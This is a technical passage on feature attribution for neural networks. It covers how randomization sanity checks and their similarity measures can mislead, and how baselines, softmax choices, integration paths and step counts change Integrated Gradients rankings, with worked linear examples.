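Tests on weather models are closer to an ordinary ranking of features, because the inputs are named variables such as temperature or humidity at a given altitude. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) use IG to rank the 166 input fields of a global forecasting model, where each field is one variable at one time. They randomized all the weights at once, using five random seeds, and tested forecasts of Hurricane Laura, 50 randomly chosen forecasts, and 50 forecasts with very large errors.

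Their main improvement was to compare the random models with each other, as a control, as well as with the trained model. If the trained model's scores are as similar to a random model's as two random models' scores are to each other, the scores show no effect of training. For the rankings they used Kendall's correlation, which counts how many pairs of fields appear in the same order in both lists and how many in the opposite order. For the maps they used ordinary correlation, because many entries were almost zero and would have inflated Spearman's.

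IG did well here. Its maps and rankings for the trained model resembled those for the random models less than the random models' maps and rankings resembled each other. Gradient times input did about as well. The distance factor still had some effect, though. The maps had almost nothing in common with the input fields, but the ranking of the variables was still correlated with a ranking by the size of each field's values.

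*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer pass for Aurora, a large weather model. After full randomization, the IG map became nearly constant in all 15 runs (three forecasts with five random seeds each), and the gradient map in 10. The IG maps kept, on average, about 0.006% of their original variation. This shows that the maps depend on Aurora's learned weights, but it is weak evidence that the feature ranking does. A randomized model that barely responds to its inputs gives tiny scores everywhere, and multiplying tiny gradients by the distance from the baseline could still rank the features in an order similar to the original.

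### Running the tests on a table of features

For a network that predicts from a table, such as one that assesses loan applicants, the weight test takes a few steps:

1. Compute the scores on a fixed set of test examples, and rank the features by mean absolute score.
2. Make at least 20 copies of the network, replace all the weights in each with fresh random values, and compute the scores again with the same examples and the same baseline or background data.
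3. Compute the absolute rank correlation between the trained ranking and each random ranking.
4. Compute it between pairs of random rankings too, as Lucatelli and colleagues did.

The test needs many random copies because short rankings often agree by chance. For two unrelated rankings of $d$ features, Spearman's correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d-1}$. This is 0.04 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit but 0.33 for ten features, so a single correlation of 0.4 between rankings of ten features is little evidence that they are related. Averaging the correlation over 20 random copies reduces the standard deviation for ten features to about 0.07.

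The comparison among random copies is useful because the units of a feature can determine its rank. SHAP is affected in the same way as IG. In a linear model with independent features, the mean absolute SHAP value is the size of the weight times the feature's typical spread. Suppose the typical spread is 20 for income (in thousands of dollars), 10 for age and 0.5 for missed payments:

| Weights (income, age, missed payments) | Mean absolute SHAP | Ranking |
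|---|---|---|
| Trained: 0.01, 0.005, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.05, 0.4 | missed payments, income, age |
| Random: 0.3, −0.5, 0.4 | 6, 5, 0.2 | income, age, missed payments |
| Random: −0.6, 0.2, 0.7 | 12, 2, 0.35 | income, age, missed payments |

The rankings from the two random models have a correlation of 1, purely because of the units. The trained model's ranking has a correlation of −0.5 with both. Training changed the ranking, so SHAP passes. If the trained ranking had also been income, age, missed payments, we could not have told whether it came from the data or from measuring income in thousands.

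Dividing each feature by its spread before training removes this ambiguity. The random scores are then the sizes of the weights, and the correlation between the two random rankings in the example falls from 1 to −0.5. The trained ranking stays the same as long as training finds the same function, with the weights rescaled to match.

The label test involves shuffling the outcome column, retraining the same kind of network, and comparing the rankings in the same way over several shuffles. A small network may be unable to memorize thousands of shuffled outcomes. It will then predict nearly the same value for everyone, and its scores will shrink towards zero and fall in an arbitrary order. Training both networks on fewer rows, or with less regularization (the penalties that discourage memorizing), can solve this. Recording the training accuracy and the total size of the scores beside the correlation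 helps avoid counting a network that failed to memorize the outcomes as a pass. The label test also works for models made of decision trees, which have no layers of weights to randomize.

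## How much does passing or failing a randomization test prove?

Critics of the randomization tests mostly accept that attribution scores should depend on the learned weights. They object to how researchers prepared the scores, chose the tasks, randomized the networks and compared the maps. These objections weaken some of the 2018 conclusions more than others.

### Signs and shared zeros

The dispute began with a workshop paper that preceded "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of IG, replied in *A Note about* that two choices in the analysis had produced this result for IG.

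One choice was to include the black background, nearly 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image, which scores zero by construction. If a fraction $p$ of the features score zero in both of two long lists, and the rest are in unrelated orders, the absolute rank correlation comes to about

$$\frac{3p}{1 + p + p^2}.$$

The expected rank correlation between the absolute attributions of two unrelated networks is 0.86 when half the features are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, so the networks would seem to rank the pixels almost identically. The same can happen in a table with many yes/no columns, where most entries equal the zero baseline.

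Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits using only the pixels that aren't black. The absolute correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, but it levelled off at about 0.4. The distance factor in IG's formula explains the remaining correlation. When they multiplied the same image by two independent random vectors, the products had an average correlation of 0.424.

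The other choice was to ignore signs. When signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included, because their zero scores then sit in the middle of each list, between the positive and negative scores. In maps that show the sign, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as more layers became random.

This reply refutes the claim that IG hardly depends on the weights. It is a weaker defense of the importance ranking, where the relevant figure is 0.4, the part of the order that comes from pixel brightness and would be the same in any network. Sundararajan and Taly tested only IG on MNIST, and wrote that they had not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown them to be untrustworthy.

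### When a random network gives the right map

An MNIST image contains one digit and nothing else, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit. The correct map for a trained network also highlights the digit. The two maps then look similar even if the attribution method describes both networks correctly.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, put this objection in terms of causal inference. The task determines which images we test on, and it also determines what the trained network has learned, so it can make the maps agree for reasons unrelated to the attribution method. They propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks:

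$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 test corresponds to using only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

They then designed tasks for which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to tell them from the whole digits. Its Guided Backpropagation maps for whole digits clearly differed from those of a random network. In another task, an image could contain a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted whichever object mattered. A third task used pairs of small photographs,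 such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps covered only the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both photographs. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed on the two-object tasks.

So Guided Backpropagation doesn't ignore the model altogether. The evidence is a set of example maps for two attribution methods, without similarity scores, but the differences are easy to see. The original result still matters to anyone debugging an ordinary classifier, because on a picture of a single object, a Guided Backpropagation map can look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

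Averaging over tasks also makes the test much easier to pass, since one task with clearly different maps is usually enough to move $\Lambda$ away from zero. Yona and Greenfeld concede that this version of the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) also found, without building special tasks, that the same attribution method can perform very differently when the model and task change, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023). A verdict on a method is therefore most reliable for the kind of network and data it was tested on.

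### Why noise passes the test

Binder and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, raised a more basic problem with the similarity measures. SSIM compares two maps, $A$ and $B$, patch by patch:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2\bar A \bar B}{c_1 + \bar A^2 + \bar B^2} \cdot \frac{c_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c_2 + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}.$$

Here $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the average scores in the patch, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants, var is the variance, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when high scores in one map tend to coincide with high scores in the other. Two identical patches have an SSIM of 1.

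If the scores are random noise, drawn independently for each map, the covariance is zero on average, so the numerator of the second fraction averages $c_2$. The first fraction can't exceed 1, because $2\bar A \bar B$ is at most $\bar A^2 + \bar B^2$. With scores between 0 and 1, a typical $c_2$ of 0.0009 and a variance of 0.05 in each patch, the SSIM of two noise maps is at most 0.009 on average. With the same $c_2$ and variances, two maps with equal averages and a covariance of 0.03 have an SSIM of 0.60.

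The randomization test counts low similarity as success, so noise scores almost perfectly. Binder and colleagues prove that among attributions with non-negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. They prove the same for rank correlation, whose numerator is the covariance of the ranks. If methods were ranked by this test, a random-number generator that uses neither the model nor the image would be at or near the top.

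No one would use such a generator, but the gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. Suppose the noise-free parts of a method's two maps have a correlation of 0.8, and noise makes up half the variance of each map. The measured correlation is then $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. Another method, with no noise and a true correlation of 0.4, gets the same similarity score, even though randomizing the weights changed its maps far more than it changed the noise-free parts of the first method's maps.

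### What random upper layers leave in place

During most of a cascading randomization, the lower layers still have their trained weights. Binder and colleagues write such a network as

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R),$$

where $\phi$ is the trained lower part, $g$ is the upper part and $\theta_R$ are the random weights. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the whole network can't respond to it either, whatever the weights in $g$. A correct attribution has to give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization, and the agreement raises the similarity.

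They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomizing the rest five times. For one photograph of a man holding a fish, the LRP maps still highlighted the man's face and hat and the fish's outline, and gave little weight to the lake. The lake already mattered little to the activations at layer 12, so its low score after randomization was correct.

Features that $\phi$ does respond to can also keep their importance. Suppose one group of activations is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in another group, and random weights with mean zero combine them all in one unit. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the small group's total equals or exceeds it is at most

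$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of small activations}}{\text{number of large activations}}}.$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this chance is about 6%. It rises to 17% if there are nine times as many small activations as large ones. An importance ranking ignores sign, which doubles these chances to 13% and 34%. Large activations therefore usually still dominate, though less reliably when there are many small ones. This is the same mechanism as IG's distance factor, with internal activations in place of pixel values. The theorem covers only a single unit, so the support for whole networks comes from examples like the fish.

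Skip connections preserve even more. In a residual network such as ResNet, each block adds its result to a copy of its own input, and the copy travels along a connection that has no weights to randomize. When we randomize one layer, we can approximate the network near a given input as

$$\hat f(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x),$$

where only $A$ depends on the random weights. An attribution with the linearity property gives each feature its score for $A$ plus its score for $B$. Suppose three features score $(6, 3, 0)$ for $B$, and their scores for $A$ change from $(1, -1, 0.5)$ to $(-0.5, 1, -1)$. The totals go from $(7, 2, 0.5)$ to $(5.5, 4, -1)$, and the order by size stays the same. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues found that the outputs for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated after they randomized a single layer. An attribution that changed completely would have misdescribed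 a model that had changed only partly.

These arguments justify some similarity only while part of the network is still trained. In the 2018 experiments, Guided Backpropagation maps persisted even after every layer was randomized, and IG also keeps some of its ranking on fully random networks. The objections that apply to those results are the ones about the task and the distance factor.

### Occlusion gives a different order

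Binder and colleagues began by showing that an occlusion test and the randomization test rank attribution methods in roughly opposite orders. In an occlusion test, we hide the regions that an attribution scores highest and measure how far the network's confidence falls. They ran this test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each image, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring square patches, one after another, with the same patches from a blurred copy. Confidence fell substantially more when the patches were chosen by Guided Backpropagation or several versions of LRP than when they were chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or IG.

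The occlusion result doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation explains the network better. Blurring mainly removes edges, so a method that partly reconstructs the image's edges could do well on almost any classifier. The test also averages the scores within each patch, which may favour smooth maps over noisy ones. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the altered images are partly implausible and that hiding regions another way would give different results. They argue that occlusion at least tests the trained model that people want to understand, while the randomization test replaces it with one nobody would use. So a method can do badly in the randomization test and still be useful for locating the regions a trained network depends on.

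### Two repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their smooth version deals with noise. It makes $N$ copies of the image with slight random changes, averages the attributions over the copies, and only then compares the trained network with the randomized one:

$$\rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(x + \eta_i, f),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(x + \eta_i, \hat f_l)\right).$$

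Here $\Phi$ is the attribution method, $\eta_i$ the added noise, $\hat f_l$ the network randomized up to layer $l$, and $\rho$ the similarity measure. Randomization starts from the input side, so no trained layers remain below the random ones.

With 50 copies, the SSIM of gradient-based methods rose strongly on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, while that of methods with modified backward passes hardly changed. This confirms that noise had made the gradient-based methods look better on the test. But the largest gap between any two of the seven methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference, so most of the gap must have another cause. The smooth test also evaluates an averaged attribution, which for the plain gradient amounts to SmoothGrad. Its result may therefore not apply to a single unaveraged map.

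The efficient version avoids comparing maps altogether. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complicated the attribution becomes. The scores go into $B$ bins, and the entropy of the resulting histogram is

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. The result of the test is the relative rise $(\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e))/\xi(e)$, from the trained network's scores $e$ to the random network's scores $\hat e$. If the trained scores fill four bins in the shares 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is 0.59. If the random scores fill them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is 1.28, a rise of 118%. Hedström and colleagues expect a rise because a random network's output is less certain, so an attribution that follows the network should contain less information.

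This removes the advantage that unrelated noise has under SSIM, but a histogram doesn't record which feature received which score. The scores $(10, 1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1, 10)$ have the same entropy, so completely reversing the ranking gives a result of zero. Entropy can also fail to rise when an attribution depends on the weights. Kernel SHAP gave every patch the same score on a randomized ResNet-50. All of those scores fall into one bin, so the entropy is zero and the result is −100%, even though the map has lost everything it showed before. The efficient test can supplement a rank correlation, but it can't replace one for someone who wants to use the ranking.

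### Verdicts that depend on the similarity measure

Two papers from 2026 show how far the choice of measure can change the result. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, introduce SplitLRP, which splits a ReLU network into two parts with only non-negative weights and applies LRP to them. They randomized the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps for 566 photographs:

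| Method | Rank correlation | HOG similarity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| IG | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| DeconvNet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

SplitLRP depends on the weights more than IG does when measured by SSIM, but less when measured by rank correlation. Randomizing the weights leaves SplitLRP's ranking almost unchanged, while IG's becomes nearly unrelated to the original. The rank correlations fit the theorem in *When Explanations Lie* that chains of non-negative matrices lose the influence of the later layers.

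SSIM can be low for identical rankings because it compares the values of the scores. Treated as one patch, the scores $(0, 0.1, 0.2, 1)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8, 1)$ have an SSIM of about 0.62 and a rank correlation of 1. The gradient's relatively high rank correlation in the table is probably due to signs again. The experiments used Captum, a software library that returns the absolute value of the gradient by default, so the gradient's 0.42 is an absolute correlation and IG's 0.10 is a signed one.

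*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) reports a conflict in the other direction. Its model, a small transformer for medical images, scores each image patch as part of its prediction. After full randomization, the scores for 28 images had an average cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like a clear failure. But their rank correlation was −0.163, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 11%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and nearly equal. For example, $(1.0, 1.1, 1.2)$ and $(1.2, 1.1, 1.0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the features in opposite orders.

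IG's top patches overlapped by 22.5% with those from a random network, the second-highest overlap of the six methods. This doesn't support Angelakis's conclusion that IG was the most clearly sensitive to the weights on all four measures in the study. Someone who looked only at the top of an IG ranking would have seen more agreement with the random network than the rank correlation of 0.086 suggests. For a ranking, the absolute rank correlation and the overlap among the top features are the measures to report, since both concern the order that people read.

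### What follows from a pass or a failure

Reversing all of a method's rankings, so that the least important feature comes first, doesn't change the rank correlation between the trained network's ranking and the random network's, because both lists are reversed. A method that always ranks the features correctly therefore gets the same score as one that always exactly reverses the correct order. Passing can show that a ranking depends on the weights, provided that noise doesn't explain the change, but not that the ranking is right.

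A failure is more informative if all the weights were randomized, features that score zero by construction were left out, and the trained network's ranking resembles a random network's as closely as two random networks' rankings resemble each other. We would then have obtained much the same ranking without training, so the ranking is not evidence of what the network learned. It may still happen to be correct, as an attribution map of an MNIST digit can be.

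The similarity score does not reliably show which of two methods is better. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to compare methods that pass. They also warn against adjusting a method's settings to lower its similarity score, because the easiest way to lower it may be to make the attribution noisier.

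## How can the choice of baseline change an Integrated Gradients ranking?

The factor $x_i - x_i'$ in IG's formula leaves traces of the input in the maps of random networks. It also makes a trained network's ranking depend on the baseline $x'$, a reference input that the user has to choose. Many users accept a baseline of all zeros.

### Features at their baseline value

If a feature equals its baseline value, its distance from the baseline is zero and so is its score, however the model uses the feature. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, describe a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zero baseline, a patient's blood sugar of zero gets a score of zero, although such a level would be fatal. Similarly, in an image of a killer whale, the black parts score zero against a black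 baseline. Changing the baseline to another colour gives pixels of that colour a score of zero instead.

Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, intended missing features to score zero, which is sensible when the baseline value stands for absence. They advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own. The second condition matters because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" down to zero. Using that photograph as the baseline could fill the attribution with traces of the altered image.

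### A rank reversal in a linear model

A baseline can reverse a ranking even in the simplest model. Take $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input $(10, 4)$, where the output is 18. IG multiplies each weight by the distance from the baseline:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, $(0, 0)$ | 0 | $1 \times 10 = 10$ | $2 \times 4 = 8$ |
| Mean, $(9, 1)$ | 11 | $1 \times 1 = 1$ | $2 \times 3 = 6$ |

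Both pairs of attributions satisfy completeness. Most of the output comes from $x_1$, but $x_1$ is high for nearly everyone, so $x_2$ accounts for most of the difference from the average.

SHAP depends on its background data in the same way. In a linear model, it measures each feature relative to that feature's background mean, so background data with a mean of $(9, 1)$ also gives attributions of $(1, 6)$. If the background data come from another group with a mean of $(2, 3)$, the attributions are $(8, 2)$ and $x_1$ ranks first again.

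A linear model with nonzero weights places no limit on these reversals, because the baseline $x_i' = x_i - s_i/w_i$ produces any scores $s_i$ we choose. For example, the baseline $(5, 1.5)$ gives both features a score of 5.

Averaging absolute scores over a dataset doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a loan model gives the calendar year, which runs from 2019 to 2024, a weight of 0.01. With a zero baseline, the year scores about 20 for every applicant and may top the global ranking, although it changes predictions by at most 0.05. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show the same effect in a trained network. One of their simulated features has a mean of 2 and adds its value to the outcome. Its IG scores centre on about 2 with a zero baseline and about 0 with a mean baseline.

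### Shifting the data without changing the predictions

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built pairs of networks that make identical predictions but get different attributions. The second network receives every input with a constant vector $m$ added. To compensate, they changed the bias of each first-layer unit from $b$ to $b - w^\top m$, which gives

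$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b.$$

Everything after this step is the same in both networks, and so are the gradients. In the linear example, let $m = (-9, -1)$. The second model is $z_1 + 2z_2 + 11$, and its input is $(1, 3)$. The model still returns 18, but IG with a zero baseline now gives $(1, 6)$ instead of $(10, 8)$. Subtracting the mean from each feature is a routine step before training, and it turns a zero baseline into a mean baseline even if no one meant to change it.

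Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. The two networks had identical gradient maps, but their maps differed for gradient times input and for IG with a zero baseline. IG with a black baseline gave the same maps for both networks, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data. It failed when the shift was a checkerboard, since no uniformly coloured image could match that shift. Finally, they calculated a shift from a hand-drawn cat. The digit stayed visible, but the cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from IG with either baseline.

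IG passes all these tests if we shift the baseline by the same $m$, because $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$. The cat therefore appears because the baseline doesn't match the way the data are encoded, not because IG's formula is wrong. This mismatch is easy to spot when it produces a picture of a cat, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice it in a language or audio model, and it is no easier to spot in a table of numbers.

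### Adding one function to every class score

In a classifier we also have to choose which output to explain. The network usually computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose we add the same function $g(x)$ to every raw score. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each raw score changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single raw score is meaningless on its own.

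IG adds up these gradients, so it has the same weakness. Suppose class A has the score $2x_1 + x_2$ and class B has the score 0. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, IG for A's raw score is $(2, 1)$. Adding $3x_2$ to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, but IG for A's raw score becomes $(2, 4)$, which reverses the ranking. IG for the probability of A is about $(0.30, 0.15)$ in both versions. Explaining the difference between the two raw scores also avoids the problem, because the added term cancels.

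Training can't remove an unwanted $g$, since the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives an example with an image classifier, where $g$ is a multiple of the activations in one of the pooling layers. The alteration changed the heatmaps based on raw scores but not those based on probabilities.

Probabilities also have a drawback. Near 0 or 1, their gradients can be almost zero while a raw score is still changing, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) explains. IG is less affected than the plain gradient because it also includes gradients from the part of the path where the probability is rising.

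### Unrealistic inputs along the path

With a black baseline, the path to a photograph consists of darker copies of it. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, along this path. The score for the correct class rose early and then levelled off, which is called saturation, so the largest gradients came from very dark images. Much of the attribution therefore reflects the network's behaviour on images unlike those it was trained on.

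A small example shows that this can change a ranking. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be yes/no features that only take the values 0 and 1, and compare

$$f = 2x_1 + x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad h = 2x_1 + x_2 + 6x_1(1 - x_1)x_2 .$$

The extra term is zero whenever $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so the two models agree on every input that can occur. IG's path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ passes through points such as $(0.5, 0.5)$, where they disagree. The extra term contributes

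$$\int_0^1 6(1 - 2\alpha)\alpha\, d\alpha = -1 \quad\text{to } x_1, \qquad \int_0^1 6\alpha(1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = 1 \quad\text{to } x_2 .$$

The scores are $(2, 1)$ for $f$ and $(1, 2)$ for $h$, so the behaviour of $h$ on impossible inputs reverses the ranking. Shapley values with the same baseline are $(2, 1)$ for both models, because they use only the models' outputs at the four corners.

### Too few integration steps

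With too few steps, the sum that approximates IG's integral can jump over a steep rise. Consider

$$f(x) = \min(1, 25x_1) + 0.8x_2$$

at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline. The exact scores are $(1, 0.8)$, but the whole contribution of $x_1$ arises in the first 4% of the path. Sundararajan and colleagues' formula, which evaluates the gradient at the end of each step, gives:

| Steps | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Completeness gap |
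|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 14% |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 5% |

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the scores and $f(x) - f(x')$, shown here as a percentage of $f(x) - f(x')$. The gap reveals the problem, and the ranking is correct only in the last row. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network that they describe as highly nonlinear.

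A small gap is necessary for accurate scores but doesn't guarantee them, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, estimates of $(0.8, 1)$ would also add up to 1.8. A useful second test is to double the number of steps and check that the order stays the same. Neither check tests whether the baseline suits the purpose, since completeness holds for every baseline.

### Experiments with different baselines

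The clearest demonstration on real features comes from climate research. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a small network on simulated maps of yearly temperature. From one map, it estimates the global mean temperature averaged over many simulations, which removes natural year-to-year variation. For a map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C, and they explained this one prediction with four baselines:

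| Baseline | Output at baseline | Sum of scores | Where the largest scores are |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

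The Himalayas ranked among the most important regions with a nineteenth-century baseline, but not with a baseline of zero. IG and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for networks, gave almost identical maps for each baseline, so the baseline mattered far more than the method. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the agreement between the two methods to a simple network and a nearly linear task.

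The scores depended on more than distance from the baseline. The tropical Pacific received little attribution, even though the simulated 2025 had a strong temperature pattern there that 2022 lacked. The network had apparently learned to ignore such natural swings.

To find which baseline gives the best ranking for image classifiers, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 images and recorded how fast the score for the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform random noise did better than most others. A blurred copy of the image did as well as these when the test removed pixels by blurring them. This suggests that how well a baseline does in such a test depends partly on how closely it resembles the removal method.

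*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18. Its measure, DiffID, is high when adding the top-ranked pixels quickly restores the prediction and deleting them quickly destroys it. Guided IG and Spectral IG are variants of IG that follow a different path.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
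|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing IG's baseline from zero to a blurred image improved its result more than switching to Guided IG did. The best method also depended on the baseline: Guided IG performed best with the mean image, and Spectral IG with the zero and blurred baselines. A comparison of attribution methods that uses one baseline may therefore not hold for another.

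### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with a distribution $D$, often the training data, and averages IG over it:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

In practice, we repeatedly draw a training example and a random point on the line from it to the input, then average the results.

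Expected gradients can solve the blood-sugar problem by averaging IG scores over baselines drawn from the background patients. Suppose the risk is $(x - 5)^2$, where $x$ is the blood-sugar level. The patient is at a healthy 5, while half of the background patients are at 3 and half are at 7. IG with the mean baseline of 5 gives blood sugar a score of zero. Expected gradients gives it −4, because the patient's risk is 0 and every background patient's risk is 4.

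In a linear model, averaging over baselines gives $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i'])$, the same result as a mean baseline, so a feature at its mean still scores zero. We also still have to choose the distribution. A bank could compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with successful ones, and the rankings may differ. Subject knowledge can help with this choice. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another variant of IG, cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful scores than a zero baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more samples than IG to get equally close to completeness.

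### Changing the path or the weighting

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) introduced Guided IG, which changes the least important pixels first instead of changing all pixels together. This leaves less noise outside the object, but it is unclear whether it improves the ranking. Guided IG beat IG with a zero baseline in the ResNet-18 comparison. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) tested both methods on six other image networks. Guided IG did worse than IG on all six when the top pixels were deleted, and better on only two when they were inserted.

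Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) drops the distance factor. At each step along the path, it divides the change in output among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. It beat IG in 17 of the 18 comparisons that Myana and colleagues report, which cover three measures on each network. In the linear example, it gives $(3.6, 14.4)$ from the zero baseline and $(1.4, 5.6)$ from the mean, so the order no longer depends on the baseline, but it does depend on the units. If we measure $x_1$ in tens, its weight becomes 10 and the zero-baseline scores change to about $(17.3, 0.7)$. IG's scores don't change with the units. Because IDGI's do, it suits pixels, which share a scale, better than a table of ages and incomes.

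Myana and colleagues propose a method that spreads credit more evenly so that the scores are less sensitive to noise. Its weights are proportional to $e^{g_i^2/\tau}$, where $g_i$ is the gradient and $\tau$ controls the spread. Since $e^0 = 1$, a feature that the model never uses still gets some credit. For $f = 2x_1$ with an unused $x_2$ and their recommended $\tau = 3$, the scores at $(1, 1)$ from a zero baseline are about $(1.58, 0.42)$. On the tests that depend only on ranking, the method outperformed the strongest competing method by an average of 0.44%.

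Redundant features need a different remedy. In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) prove that interchangeable copies of a feature receive equal IG scores when the model uses only the largest copy, so copies can fill the top ranks. For example, for $3\max(x_1, x_2, x_3) + 0.9x_4$ at an input of all ones with a zero baseline, each copy scores 1 and $x_4$ scores 0.9. Greedy PIG selects the top feature, fixes it at its actual value and runs IG again on the rest. Once one copy is fixed, the others add nothing, so $x_4$ comes second. This suits someone who wants a short list of features that preserves the prediction, but not someone who wants to credit every copy. The Greedy PIG scores in this example add up to 1.9, while the IG scores add up to 3.9.

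### The baseline as a question

Mamalakis and colleagues defend baseline dependence as useful because changing the baseline changes the question. Asking why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century is different from asking why it was cooler than the end of the twenty-first, and there is no reason to expect the same answer to both.

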